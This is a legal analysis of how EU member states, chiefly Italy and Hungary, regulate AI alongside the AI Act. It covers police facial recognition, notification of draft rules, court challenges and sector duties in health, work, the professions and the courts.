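NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) confirms that the decree as published requires judicial authorisation and bans scraped databases.

According to its own text, the draft adds no obligations to those in the AI Act. That is nearly right, since the Act prescribes most of the safeguards. But the Act requires only that orders have a time limit, and Italy chose the maximum of 15 days. Italy also chose the deadline for the authority's decision, which the Act does not set. In an emergency, a live search could therefore run for almost 48 hours before anyone outside the police has approved it. Another state could require a decision within six hours, or limit orders to two days, and also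 comply with Article 5.

The prosecutor's role may be disputed. Under the draft, the public prosecutor receives the request and "the judicial authority" approves it. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, so the same office might do both. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), an Estonian case about police access to telephone records, the Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs investigations and brings charges is not independent enough to authorise that access. Scanning the faces of everyone in a square is at least as intrusive. Italy can reply that Article 5(3) expressly requires independence only of administrative authorities, and that a search for a missing person is not a prosecution. Requiring a judge's approval would avoid the dispute.

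### Identification after the event

Police can also run facial recognition on footage recorded hours or weeks earlier. The Act classifies this use as high-risk and permits it throughout the EU without a national authorising law. Under Article 26(10), police searching for a particular suspect or convicted person must obtain approval, in advance or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to judicial review. They need no approval to make a first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence.

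Each use must be necessary to investigate a specific offence. Police may never use the technology in an untargeted way with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a real threat of crime or a search for a missing person. The opening clause at the end of Article 26(10) lets states pass stricter laws on such systems, but not looser ones.

Article 26(10) does not yet apply, because it is one of the postponed duties for Annex III systems. For police systems already on the market when those duties start, it may not apply until August 2030. In the meantime, EU data protection law for police and national statutes, which vary, limit searches of recorded footage. The ban on live identification, however, has applied since February 2025, so police and governments have a strong reason to describe a system as one that identifies people after the event.

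Italy's decree also regulates recorded footage. Studio Cataldi reports that, at places and events with particular public order needs, police may link images of faces to the identity details people gave to get their tickets. The police may run facial recognition on these images only after someone has committed a crime, and the system automatically deletes the data after seven days. This limit is stricter than Article 26(10), which sets no retention period for the footage.

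Critics object to the collection itself. Padella's *AI Act all'italiana* (July 2026) singled out the draft's databases of the faces of everyone at a public event, and argued that its exceptions, ambiguities and weak controls risked making the European guarantees meaningless.

The criticism is persuasive, because the limits in Article 26(10) apply to searching for faces and not to collecting them beforehand. Suppose 50,000 people attend a football match. Under the provisions on live identification, police with a judicial order could look for one wanted person in the crowd. Under the provisions on events, police could store 50,000 faces linked to names for a week, even if nobody at the match was under suspicion when it began. The later search would be targeted, so it would probably comply with the AI Act. Whether police may store the faces at all depends mainly on whether the storage is necessary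 and proportionate under data protection law.

### Hungary's extension to petty offences

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament, then controlled by Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party, passed Act III of 2025. The government said the law was meant to stop Budapest Pride, the capital's annual LGBTQ march. The law banned assemblies that breached an existing prohibition on portraying homosexuality or gender transition to minors. According to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law, people who attended a banned protest could be fined up to €500.

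The same law widened police use of facial recognition. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026), a set of proposals from several civil society groups, explains the change. Previously, police could use automated face comparison only for crimes and for petty offences that can lead to detention. Since 15 April 2025 they have been able to use it for any petty offence, including attending a banned march and jaywalking.

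If Hungary's identification is live, it breaches Article 5, because petty offences are not among the 16 serious crimes and none of them carries a four-year sentence. No national law could make it lawful, even one that copied every step of the Italian procedure. But if the identification takes place after the event, the AI Act imposed hardly any conditions on it in 2025.

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe argues that the system counts as real-time because it can take in newly recorded images and identify people automatically through a direct connection to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences, whereas an after-the-event system works on material that existed independently beforehand. The wording of the Hungarian statute supports this. The amended text lists preventing and interrupting petty offences among the purposes of the register of face profiles, and police can interrupt an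 offence only while it is happening.

Hungary could argue that what a system can do differs from what officers do with it, and that an officer who photographs a marcher and submits the picture the following week is not identifying anyone live. The Act's definition rules out part of this defence, because it includes short delays to stop police from avoiding the ban by waiting a little. But it sets no number of minutes or hours at which a delay becomes significant, so the same software could fall under the ban or outside it depending on how quickly an officer sends a photograph. On balance, Liberties has the better argument for use at a march, where the system is useful to police largely because it gives fast results.

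There is little evidence of what the police did. *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, by the civic freedoms campaign group ECNL, reports that people saw facial recognition vans at the 2025 Pride marches in Budapest and Pécs, but these sightings do not show that the police used the vans to identify or fine anyone. *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures* (Robson, 2026) notes that about a quarter of a million people joined the Budapest march and that police did not intervene.

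The EU's response was mostly verbal. heise online's *Pride parades* reports that a Commission spokesperson criticised the law and promised that the Commission would not hesitate to act. Civil society groups asked the Commission to open infringement proceedings, in a letter quoted in Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*. More than a year after the law passed, ECNL still described the use of facial recognition in Hungary as unchallenged. The ban in Article 5 already applied when the Budapest march took place in June 2025, but the Act's rules on penalties did not apply until August.

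Orbán then lost Hungary's election of 12 April 2026, and Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats, according to eucrim's *Hungary* (2026). On 21 April, the Court of Justice ruled that the child protection law behind the Pride ban was contrary to EU law. In June, prosecutors dropped charges against a mayor and an activist over the 2025 marches, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungarian Prosecutors Drop Pride-Related Charges* (2026). Police also let the 2026 Budapest Pride go ahead, although the statute banning it was still in force, as Czene's *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (2026) noted that day.

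On 13 October parliament amended the child protection law by 139 votes to 51. Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026) explains that the new text no longer bans the portrayal of sexual and gender diversity, and protects minors only from material that can seriously harm their development. The ban on marches depends on the child protection law for its content, so the amendment removes most of the ban's effect. But the rule that extends automated facial recognition to every petty offence is in a separate statute from 2015, and neither Hürriyet Daily News nor Robson mentions a change to it. The rule was still in force in mid-June 2026. Unless parliament has amended that statute since, the police can still use facial recognition for any petty offence.

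The Hungarian Helsinki Committee and its co-signatories want parliament to restore at least the narrower rule that applied before April 2025, and then to consult the public on when facial recognition is justified. If Liberties is right about the technology, restoring the old rule would not be enough, because it covered all crimes and some petty offences, far more than Article 5 allows for live identification. Hungary would have to limit live use to the purposes in the Act and add the missing safeguards, or stop live use altogether.

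### National security and defence

Article 2(3) leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with the task. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service may therefore use live facial recognition if its national law permits this, even in a state that has passed no law under Article 5(5). States can still set their own limits. Italy's Law 132/2025, for example, excludes national security and defence activities from most of its provisions but requires those who carry them out to respect constitutional rights.

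The Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. According to Recital 24, a system built for the army or an intelligence service comes under the Act once someone uses it, even temporarily, for civilian purposes, law enforcement or public security. Police who borrow such a system to find a burglar, for example, must follow the Act.

National security is sometimes hard to separate from public security. Surveillance of a suspected terrorist cell may serve both, and an intelligence service and a police force may watch the same people with the same cameras. But enforcing a ban on a peaceful march is ordinary police work, so the Hungarian government could not have avoided Article 5 by calling it national security.

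## How the Commission and the courts check national AI rules

A national AI rule that goes further than EU law allows stays in force until somebody acts against it. The Commission can object while the rule is still a draft and can sue the member state once it becomes law. National judges can refuse to apply the rule in cases before them.

### Notification of draft rules

Directive 2015/1535 requires member states to send the Commission their draft technical regulations before adopting them. The Commission publishes the drafts in the Technical Regulation Information System (TRIS) database, where companies and other governments can read them and respond. The aim is to find trade barriers before they become law.

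A technical regulation can be a compulsory requirement for a product, such as a rule on its design, testing or labelling, or a ban on making, selling or using it. The term also covers rules aimed specifically at information society services, which are services normally provided for payment, at a distance, electronically and at the user's request. Most chatbots fit this definition, so a state that wants to require chatbots to label their answers must notify the draft rule.

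Many other AI rules fall outside the directive. A duty on doctors to tell patients about AI, for example, regulates medical practice, not a product or an online service. In *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”*, the EU law scholar Burelli (2025) therefore treats the Italian bill's rules on healthcare and the courts as irrelevant to the directive. The directive also exempts provisions that merely comply with a binding EU act, so a law that only implements such an act need not go through TRIS.

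After notifying a draft, the state must wait three months before adopting it. For one Italian draft that reached Brussels on 7 October 2024, the European Commission's *Comunicazione della Commissione* (2024) gives 8 January 2025 as the end of this standstill. During the standstill, the Commission or another member state can respond in two main ways:

- **Comments** oblige the state to take the criticism into account as far as possible, but it can still adopt the draft when the three months are over.
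- **A detailed opinion** states that the draft may obstruct free movement. It extends the standstill to four months for rules on online services and to six for most rules on products, counted from the day the Commission received the draft. The state must also report what it intends to do about the objection.

If the Commission announces that it will propose EU legislation on the same subject, the wait can grow to twelve months. None of these responses is a veto. Even if the Commission does not respond, it can still sue later, and national courts can reach their own view.

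### What happens if a state does not notify

The directive sets no penalty for skipping notification, but the Court of Justice created an effective one in *CIA Security* (C-194/94, 1996) by holding that national judges must refuse to apply a technical regulation that the state failed to notify. Nobody can therefore enforce such a regulation against a private party. CIA Security sold an alarm system in Belgium, and two competitors told customers that it lacked the approval required by Belgian rules, which Belgium had never notified. CIA sued the competitors for unfair trading, and they asked the court to stop its sales.

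*Unilever* (C-443/98, 2000) extended this to states that notify but do not wait. Italy had notified a bill on olive oil labelling and then adopted it during the standstill. Unilever delivered oil to an Italian firm, which refused to pay because the labels did not comply with the new law. The Court held that the judge had to disregard the labelling law even in a contract dispute between two companies. It reasoned that the usual bar on relying on a directive against another private person did not apply, because this directive gives companies no rights or duties and only makes the national rule inapplicable.

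An AI company using this defence only has to show that the national rule is a technical regulation and that the state did not follow the notification procedure. It does not have to prove that the rule conflicts with the AI Act. To fix the defect, the state has to notify the rule and adopt it again.

However, the defence does not make a whole statute unenforceable. In *CIA Security*, the Court treated the rules on approving alarm systems as a technical regulation, but not the rules on licensing security firms. In *Lemmens* (C-226/97, 1998), a Dutch motorist accused of drink-driving argued that the Netherlands had not notified its rules on breathalysers. He lost because using the breathalyser reading as evidence against him did not hinder trade in breathalysers.

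### Providers established in another member state

Even a state that follows the TRIS procedure may be unable to apply its rule to companies based elsewhere in the EU. Under the country-of-origin rule in the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, the state where an online service provider is established supervises it. Other member states may not restrict its services on grounds within the field the directive coordinates, which includes most requirements for starting and running an online service.

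Another state can depart from the rule to protect minors, public health, public security or consumers, among other listed interests. But it may act only against "a given" service. Unless the matter is urgent, it must first inform the Commission and ask the home state to act.

In *Google Ireland* (C-376/22, 2023), the Court ruled that a general law covering a whole category of services is not a measure against "a given" service. Austria had required large communication platforms, wherever established, to set up procedures for complaints about illegal content and to publish regular reports. Google, Meta and TikTok, which all serve the EU from Ireland, objected. Under the ruling, Austria could not rely on the exception. If it could, a platform would have to obey the laws of every state where it has users, which would undermine supervision by its home state.

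In May 2024 the Court applied the same reasoning to Italy, which had required online intermediaries such as Airbnb and Amazon to join a national register, supply information about their business and pay a contribution. Italy argued that these duties helped it enforce an EU regulation on online platforms. The Court held that this did not justify imposing them on companies established in other member states. A government that defends an extra AI duty as support for the AI Act could expect a similar ruling.

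Suppose France required every chatbot to remind its users once an hour that they are talking to a machine. The duty would apply to a provider in Lyon but not, after *Google Ireland*, to one in Dublin. It could also apply to a company that serves France from California, because the country-of-origin rule protects only providers established in the EU. Such a duty can therefore burden the state's own start-ups most, while the largest firms avoid it through their Irish subsidiaries.

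The country-of-origin rule has less effect on the duties of people who use AI inside the country. A French hospital must obey French law on the treatment of its patients, whoever supplies its software. The E-Commerce Directive does not cover data protection or taxation, and its country-of-origin rule does not apply to copyright or to contractual obligations in consumer contracts.

These exclusions matter for an Italian rule on children. Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) prints the two chambers' versions of the AI bill side by side. The Senate's version required parental consent before a child under 14 could access AI technologies. The Chamber of Deputies extended this requirement to the processing of the child's data and tied the rule to the GDPR. When an online service relies on consent to process a child's data, the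 GDPR lets each state set the age, between 13 and 16, below which a parent must consent. The Italian provision can therefore bind a chatbot provider in Dublin as a data protection rule, but it would probably not bind that provider as a general condition for access to chatbots.

### Infringement proceedings and national courts

Once a national rule is law, the Commission can open infringement proceedings against the state under Article 258 TFEU. It first sends a letter of formal notice, then a reasoned opinion with a deadline, and then it can bring the case before the Court of Justice. A state that loses must change its law, and if it does not, the Commission can return to the Court and ask for financial penalties. The process often takes years. The Commission is also free to decide whether to open proceedings, so a company or citizen harmed by a national rule can complain to the Commission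 but cannot make it sue.

A private party has more control in a national court. A firm appealing against a fine, for instance, can argue that the national rule behind it breaches EU law. The judge must first try to interpret the rule in a way that fits EU law. If the meaning of EU law is unclear, the judge can ask the Court of Justice to clarify it (a preliminary reference), and a court of last instance generally must. If the conflict remains, the judge must set the national rule aside.

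This last duty comes from *Simmenthal* (1978), in which an importer challenged the fees Italy charged for health inspections of beef at the border. Under Italian doctrine at the time, only the Constitutional Court could remove a statute that conflicted with European law. The Court of Justice held that every national judge must disregard such a statute without waiting for parliament or a constitutional court to remove it. The statute stays in force, and other people may have to bring their own cases until parliament repeals it or a higher court's ruling settles the matter.

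A judge can set a national rule aside only in favour of an EU rule with direct effect. Some parts of the AI Act meet this test easily, such as Article 50 on the transparency of AI-generated content, which Burelli describes as clear, precise and unconditional. Such a rule is harder to find in a dispute over an app on which the Act imposes no special duties, because the argument that the Act pre-empts national law depends largely on a recital. The app's maker would do well to also invoke the treaty freedoms for goods and services, which have direct effect.

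In *Fratelli Costanzo* (1989), the Court of Justice held that administrative authorities, including regulators, must also refuse to apply national rules that conflict with EU law. Agrati (2025), in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*, doubts that this will work for AI. Officials will be the first to apply the law, and they cannot refer questions to the Court. Agrati expects them to follow the more familiar Italian text, even where it conflicts with the AI Act. Companies would then have to go to court at their own expense to correct the error.

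### The Commission's opinion on the Italian bill

Italy's AI bill shows how much the Commission can achieve before a bill becomes law. The government drafted it in spring 2024, before the EU gave the AI Act final approval. According to Agrati, Italy notified the bill on 2 August 2024, the day after the Act entered into force, and identified technical rules in Article 5, on public purchasing, and Article 23, on marking AI-generated content.

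The Commission answered at the very end of the three months with a detailed opinion, the stronger of the two responses. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation* numbers it C(2024) 7814 and dates it 5 November 2024, while Burelli and Agrati both date it 4 November. In the opinion, the Commission warned Italy that it could face infringement proceedings if it ignored the objections.

Accounts of the opinion's scope differ. Burelli and Agrati, both relying on a notice in the Chamber's records, describe it as an opinion on Articles 5 and 23. Hogan Lovells describes a much longer list of criticisms, including the bill's definition of AI models, the information due to patients, limits on AI in the professions and the courts, the independence of the national authorities, and penalties. The document may have combined a detailed opinion on the two notified articles with comments on the rest of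 the bill, as the Commission's replies sometimes do. Parliament's later changes addressed most of the points on the longer list, which supports Hogan Lovells's account.

| Subject | Bill as notified | After parliament's changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated broadcasts and videos | Visible "IA" mark at the start and end; video platforms must let users flag AI content | Deleted |
| Public purchasing of AI | Favour suppliers that keep "critical" data in Italian data centres | Buyers may favour suppliers that keep "strategic" data there |
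| Definition of AI models | Italy's own | The AI Act's |
| Patients | Information on the use of AI, its benefits and its decision logic | Information on the use of AI |
| Professions | AI "permitted" only for support tasks | AI "aimed at" support tasks only |
| Courts | AI only for organising work and legal research | Judges alone decide on law, facts and evidence |

The Commission's clearest success was the deletion of Article 23 from the Italian bill, which prescribed an Italian acronym and its position in a broadcast. This was stricter than Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires providers to make AI-generated content detectable and deployers to disclose deepfakes, but prescribes neither the acronym nor its position.

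Burelli adds that the part on video platforms would have been unlawful even if it had added no requirements. Since *Variola* (1973), the Court of Justice has not allowed states to re-enact a regulation's rules as national law, because this hides their European origin from the people who must obey them. Even a parliament that copies an article of the AI Act word for word can therefore breach EU law.

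Parliament conceded less on data centres. The Commission objected to the preference for Italian sites, which disadvantages data centres in other member states, and to the vague word "critical". According to Hogan Lovells, the Commission recommended limiting that word to matters of national security. Some senators proposed treating data centres elsewhere in the EU the same as Italian ones, but the final text still refers only to national territory.

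The Senate also approved a stricter rule elsewhere in the bill, which required AI systems for public use to run on servers in Italy unless they were used in military operations abroad, but the Chamber removed it. Agrati argues that the remaining preference still encourages public bodies to discriminate, even though they no longer have to. That seems right, since a foreign supplier that loses a contract because of the preference is harmed just as much when the authority had a choice. However, the law also requires authorities to respect competition rules and the principle of non-discrimination, which such a supplier could cite in court.

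The new wording for the professions seems to change little in substance, because it still limits AI to support tasks, whether or not the system is high-risk. Burelli had expected parliament to drop explicit restrictions on systems that are not high-risk but keep the sector-specific rules, which mattered more politically. Agrati concluded in July 2025 that infringement proceedings were still a risk.

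Italy respected the standstill. The Senate first approved the bill on 20 March 2025, after even the six-month period had ended, and parliament gave final approval in September. A company therefore cannot rely on *Unilever* to challenge the provisions Italy notified, although it can still argue that they conflict with the AI Act or the treaties.

### What Article 3(5) does in court

The law contains two clauses meant to prevent such conflicts. Article 1(2) requires courts and officials to interpret and apply the law in conformity with the AI Act (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). The original bill referred only to EU law in general, and *Principi e finalità della legge italiana*, a commentary on the law, traces the new wording to a parliamentary amendment. Article 3(5) adds that the law creates no obligations "for AI systems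 and for general-purpose AI models" beyond those in the AI Act. That clause was already in the Senate's version of March 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts attributes it to the Commission's scrutiny under TRIS.

Lawyers disagree about how much Article 3(5) changes. Bokszczanin-Gołaś (2026), in *Italian Law No. 132/2025 as the First National Implementation Act*, argues that it turns the AI Act from a minimum standard into both a minimum and a maximum, and so gives up Italy's freedom to give people stronger protection. A&O Shearman, in *Law No. 132 of September 23, 2025*, says the law "raises the bar" on transparency, controls, training and documentation, and extends these safeguards to low-risk uses.

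Bokszczanin-Gołaś overstates the clause's effect. An Italian statute cannot change how far an EU regulation harmonises the law. Where the AI Act is exhaustive, it already prevented Italy from going further before Italy passed its own law. Where the Act leaves room for national rules, the Italian parliament can still add them later by ordinary statute.

In court, Article 3(5) is most useful when another provision is ambiguous, as with the rule on children under 14. A provider accused of admitting a child without parental consent could argue that the rule only restates data protection law, under which not every use of a child's data depends on consent. A broader reading would create a condition for access that the AI Act does not contain, and the judge could cite Article 3(5) to reject it.

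The clause in Article 3(5) is much weaker against a duty that parliament stated plainly. Law 132/2025 requires professionals to tell clients about their use of AI, and a judge is unlikely to hold that a general principle in Article 3 cancels a specific duty in the same law. A judge could reconcile the two by reading Article 3(5) to rule out only new requirements for AI systems and models, which would not affect the duties that a lawyer or doctor owes to a client or patient. This reading gives every article some effect, but it leaves most of the additional duties in place.

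Article 3(5) would also give Italy little protection in infringement proceedings. In a 1974 case, France had kept a law that reserved certain jobs on its merchant ships for French nationals, but said it did not enforce the law against citizens of other member states. The Court still found a breach, because the text left seamen uncertain of their rights. If another article of the Italian law conflicts with the AI Act, the general assurance in Article 3(5) leaves similar uncertainty.

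### The later decrees

Decrees 160/2026 and 179/2026 are legislative decrees, which the government adopts under powers delegated by parliament. They have the same rank as Law 132/2025, and a later Italian act normally prevails over an earlier one of equal rank. But Article 76 of the Italian constitution requires legislative decrees to follow the principles and criteria parliament set when delegating the power. If Article 3(5) of Law 132/2025 is one of those principles, it binds the decrees despite their equal rank.

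Baker Botts takes that view. The wording of Article 3(5) gives it less support, because it refers to "this law" and not to decrees adopted under it. The Italian parliament also gave the government specific instructions in Article 24 of Law 132/2025, which the government cites as its authority for the new criminal provisions and the procedural rules on damages. A defendant would find it hard to argue that the government exceeded its powers by following those instructions. The argument is stronger against details on which Article 24 gives no instructions.

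The draft of Decree 160/2026 repeats the promise to add no new obligations twice in its part on police use of AI. These clauses can guide interpretation of the police rules, but they are little help to a company accused under the criminal provisions in the other part.

A company challenging one of the decrees would also have to choose between legal arguments that lead to different remedies. An ordinary Italian judge who thinks a decree exceeds the delegation must refer the question to the Constitutional Court, which can annul the provision for everyone. If the judge instead finds a conflict with directly effective EU law, the judge can set the provision aside immediately, but only in the case being heard. A defendant who wants a quick result will usually prefer the EU argument.

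It is unclear whether Italy notified either decree under Directive 2015/1535. It did use the procedure in March 2026 for guidelines on AI in public administration, as the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission* (2026) records. The draft of Decree 160/2026 reached parliament on 24 June, and NT+ Diritto reports that the decree took effect on 30 September. Italian legislation normally takes effect 15 days after publication, so the government had probably adopted the decree by mid-September. To respect a three-month standstill, it would have had to notify the draft before sending it to parliament.

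If Italy did not notify, most of the two decrees would probably survive:

- The rules on live facial recognition tell police what they may do and set no conditions for selling a product or online service.
- The presumption of a causal link in damages claims is a rule of evidence.
- Decree 179/2026, in force since 23 October according to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*, names authorities and sets sanctions. To the extent that these provisions only carry out the AI Act, they need no notification.

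The new crime is the provision most open to challenge. If it only punishes breaches of duties that the AI Act already imposes, it is probably not a technical regulation. If it adds its own safety requirements for AI products or online services, a defendant could invoke *CIA Security* and ask the criminal court not to apply them.

There appears to be no infringement case or court ruling yet on Law 132/2025 or either decree. The decrees have been in force for only a few weeks, and a company usually needs a fine, a prosecution or a lawsuit before it can put these arguments to a judge.

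## National duties in particular sectors

Most of Italy's additional duties are in the second chapter of Law 132/2025, which covers health care, work, the professions, public administration and the courts. A rule on children appears earlier, among the law's general principles. An Italian provision may repeat the AI Act, fill in a detail of it, or add a duty that the Act lacks. Anyone who obeys the Act already complies with a provision that repeats it. Judging by the text in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, Italy's official journal, most of the sector provisions add to the Act.

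| Field | Duty in Law 132/2025 | Nearest duty in the AI Act | Relation to the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care (Article 7) | Patients have a right to know that AI is in use; doctors take every decision | Articles 14 and 26: human oversight of high-risk systems | Adds |
| Work (Article 11) | Employers tell workers about certain automated systems that manage or monitor them | Article 26: notice before using a high-risk system at work | Overlaps, and adds for systems that are not high-risk |
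| Professions (Article 13) | Professionals use AI only for support and tell clients about their systems | Article 50: people must know when they are dealing with a chatbot | Adds |
| Public administration (Article 14) | Officials take each decision; authorities let people know how the AI works and keep its use traceable | Articles 26, 27 and 86: oversight, impact assessment, explanation | Specifies for high-risk systems, adds for the rest |
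| Courts (Article 15) | Judges and prosecutors decide on law, facts and evidence | Articles 14 and 26: human oversight | Adds |
| Children (Article 4) | A parent consents before a child under 14 uses AI | None; Article 5 bans systems that exploit a person's age | Adds, but largely repeats data protection law |

The Italian rules have applied since 10 October 2025, more than two years before the Act's postponed high-risk duties take effect. Until then, even Italian rules that overlap with those duties have an independent effect.

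### What each rule requires

The AI Act does not give most patients a right to know that AI is used in their care. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of such a decision, but both cover only the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage. Software that reads scans is usually high-risk because it is a medical device rather than because Annex III lists it, so a patient whose X-ray it has read can rely on neither article.

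Article 7 of the Italian law fills this gap only loosely, because it does not state who must inform the patient, when, or what happens if nobody does. A hospital could argue that a notice in the waiting room is enough.

Another paragraph of Article 7 requires AI systems in health care and the data they use to be reliable, with regular checks and updates. This requirement applies to the product itself, which the AI Act and the Medical Devices Regulation already regulate in detail. It is the health provision most open to a pre-emption challenge. A judge who wanted to uphold it could cite Article 3(5), the clause against new obligations for AI systems, and read the paragraph as a reminder of the EU rules.

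The health chapter also eases some requirements. Article 8 declares certain research on medical AI to be of significant public interest and lets public bodies, non-profit organisations, research hospitals and their private partners reuse health data stripped of direct identifiers without asking patients for consent again. They must notify the data protection authority and may start after 30 days unless the authority blocks them.

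Article 13 covers the "intellectual professions", which include lawyers, accountants, architects and engineers. Its first paragraph restricts AI to instrumental and support tasks and requires the professional's own intellectual work to prevail. The law does not explain how to measure this. If an AI assistant drafts a 40-page contract in a minute and a lawyer spends two hours correcting it, the lawyer has spent more time on it but may have contributed fewer words. A test based on judgement and responsibility would be more workable than one based on volume, which will become harder to pass as AI does more of the drafting.

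The second paragraph of Article 13 requires professionals to tell clients about the AI systems they use, in language that is "clear, simple and exhaustive". It has no exception for minor uses, so read literally, it would require an accountant to disclose an AI spelling checker.

In public administration, Italy's Law 132/2025 partly codifies what Italian judges had already decided. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled on an algorithm that had assigned teachers to schools, sometimes far from home and against their stated preferences. It held that people affected by such a decision must be able to learn how the algorithm works, and that the decision must not be left to the algorithm alone. Article 14 of the law now requires authorities to make the functioning of AI knowable and its use traceable, whatever the system's risk class. The AI Act reserves its comparable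 duties for high-risk systems, but its impact assessment is more demanding than anything in Article 14, because an authority must set out in advance who could be harmed and what it will do about it.

Article 15 reserves decisions on law, facts, evidence and court measures to the *magistrato*, a term that in Italy covers prosecutors as well as judges. Until Italy has fully implemented the AI Act, the Ministry of Justice must also authorise any trial or use of AI in the ordinary courts, after consulting the national AI authorities. A judge may use an authorised system to find precedents or summarise a file, provided that the judge decides what the evidence proves. Bokszczanin-Gołaś describes Article 15 as a categorical prohibition on AI assistance and reports that the judiciary's governing council must approve experiments, but the published text of the article contains neither the prohibition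 nor the approval requirement.

The rule on children requires a parent's consent for children under 14. Those aged 14 to 17 can consent to the processing of their own data if the information about it is easy to find and understand. The law sets no method for providers to check a user's age or a parent's identity, which is the difficult part of any such rule.

### Human oversight and the final decision

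The AI Act and the Italian law both rely on people to catch an AI system's mistakes, but in different ways. Article 14 of the Act is mainly a design rule, under which providers must build high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

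Neither article requires a person to make each decision. Under these two articles alone, a welfare agency's high-risk system could decide thousands of claims overnight while a trained official watched the results, investigated odd patterns and reversed mistakes. The Act requires people to confirm individual results only in special cases. For most remote biometric identification, for example, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

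Under Article 14 of the Italian law, a public agency that uses AI must have an official take each decision, and that official alone is responsible for it. The rule would also apply to a simple AI tool that the EU AI Act leaves almost unregulated. The GDPR's right concerning solely automated decisions narrows this difference between the Italian law and the Act, but only for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

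Under Italy's Law 132/2025, a decision reserved to an official can become a formality. The law requires only general measures on organisation and training, and does not oblige the authority to give officials enough time to examine the recommendations they receive. An official who approves 300 recommendations a day has still formally taken 300 decisions. The AI Act partly avoids this weakness by obliging providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The two sets of rules work best together because officials who must make the decision also need the means to disagree with the system's recommendation.

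Courts may treat a decision as automated even if a person formally makes it. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when it accepts or refuses a customer. An Italian court could apply the same reasoning to an official who always follows an AI system's recommendation.

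Reserving decisions for humans has the greatest drawbacks in medicine, where some software can work without a doctor. One product with European approval reports on chest X-rays by itself when it classifies them as normal with high confidence, leaving radiologists more time for the rest. An Italian hospital may buy it, but under Article 7 the decision on diagnosis "always" belongs to a doctor. If that means a doctor must review every scan, the product loses most of its value.

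Bokszczanin-Gołaś illustrates this objection with software that screens for diabetic eye disease. Such tools have matched or beaten specialists in published studies, and they are most useful where there are no specialists. Bokszczanin-Gołaś also criticises Article 7 for treating a database search like a system that recommends a treatment, and raises concerns about emergency triage and remote areas. The criticism is sound on a strict reading of the rule. On a looser reading, doctors could set the conditions under which a negative result goes out automatically and remain responsible for that choice, but the word "always" makes it risky for a hospital to rely on that reading.

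The strict reading would also give makers of autonomous diagnostic software a serious legal case against Italy's rule. They could invoke the Medical Devices Regulation, which protects compliant devices from national restrictions, and the case law on limits on use. Italy would reply that it regulates who may practise medicine, which the treaties largely leave to member states, and that its rule applies equally to Italian and foreign software.

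A challenge to the rules on officials and judges would be weaker, because there the state is deciding how its own staff exercise public power.

### What Decree 179/2026 changed

Employment changed most. Employers must tell staff about systems that affect decisions, staff can ask how much weight AI had, and sanctions based on unlawful use of AI are void. The fullest account is Coinlabs' *Intelligenza artificiale al lavoro* (2026), but its details deserve some caution because Coinlabs, a finance news site, warns that AI may have generated its articles. NT+ Lavoro's *Lavoro, nullità per le sanzioni basate sull’uso illegittimo dell’AI*, from the publisher of the business daily Il Sole 24 Ore, confirms these main points.

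According to Coinlabs, Article 41 of the decree requires that a person with real and independent power take the final decision to start, change or end an employment relationship. The requirement covers disciplinary sanctions and performance reviews. Workers cannot waive this protection, even by consenting. They can ask for an understandable explanation, obtained through a human being, of any role AI played and the main factors considered. A dismissal or other measure that breaks the rule on final decisions is void.

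The right to an explanation closely resembles Article 86 of the AI Act, but does not depend on the system being high-risk. The bigger addition is the remedy, because a void dismissal under Italian employment law normally entitles the worker to reinstatement and back pay. An employer who breaches the AI Act may have to pay a fine to the state, but that does not restore the worker's job. The prospect of reinstatement and back pay also gives workers a reason to enforce the rule themselves, without waiting for a regulator.

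Requiring "real and independent" power partly solves the problem of the formal signature. A manager lacks such power if they are not allowed to depart from the software's ranking, or need a director's permission to do so. The decree therefore requires more of employers than Law 132/2025 requires of public authorities.

Job applicants get much less protection. Coinlabs reports that searching for and selecting candidates do not count as final decisions to start an employment relationship, even when they exclude someone from later stages. If software rejected 900 of 1,000 applicants before the final hiring decision, Article 41 would therefore not protect those 900. This exclusion is odd because the EU classed recruitment as a high-risk use of AI. Data protection law still limits fully automated rejections.

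Article 42 of the decree requires employers to include AI in their ordinary workplace risk assessment if it affects how they organise work, the pace of production, how staff carry out their tasks or decisions relevant to safety. They must also inform and train workers on the specific risks. For example, a warehouse that uses software to set the picking speed would have to assess whether the pace could cause injuries or stress. The AI Act has no equivalent for low-risk systems, but EU law on health and safety at work has long required employers to assess all risks, so Article 42 mostly makes an existing duty more specific.

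Unions welcomed the new rules. In a statement carried by Il Giornale del Lazio's *Roma* (2026), the transport union FAST Confsal said that software that assigns shifts, reads vehicle data and suggests performance ratings often operates in a legal grey zone. The union's slogan was that the algorithm may support decisions but not make them.

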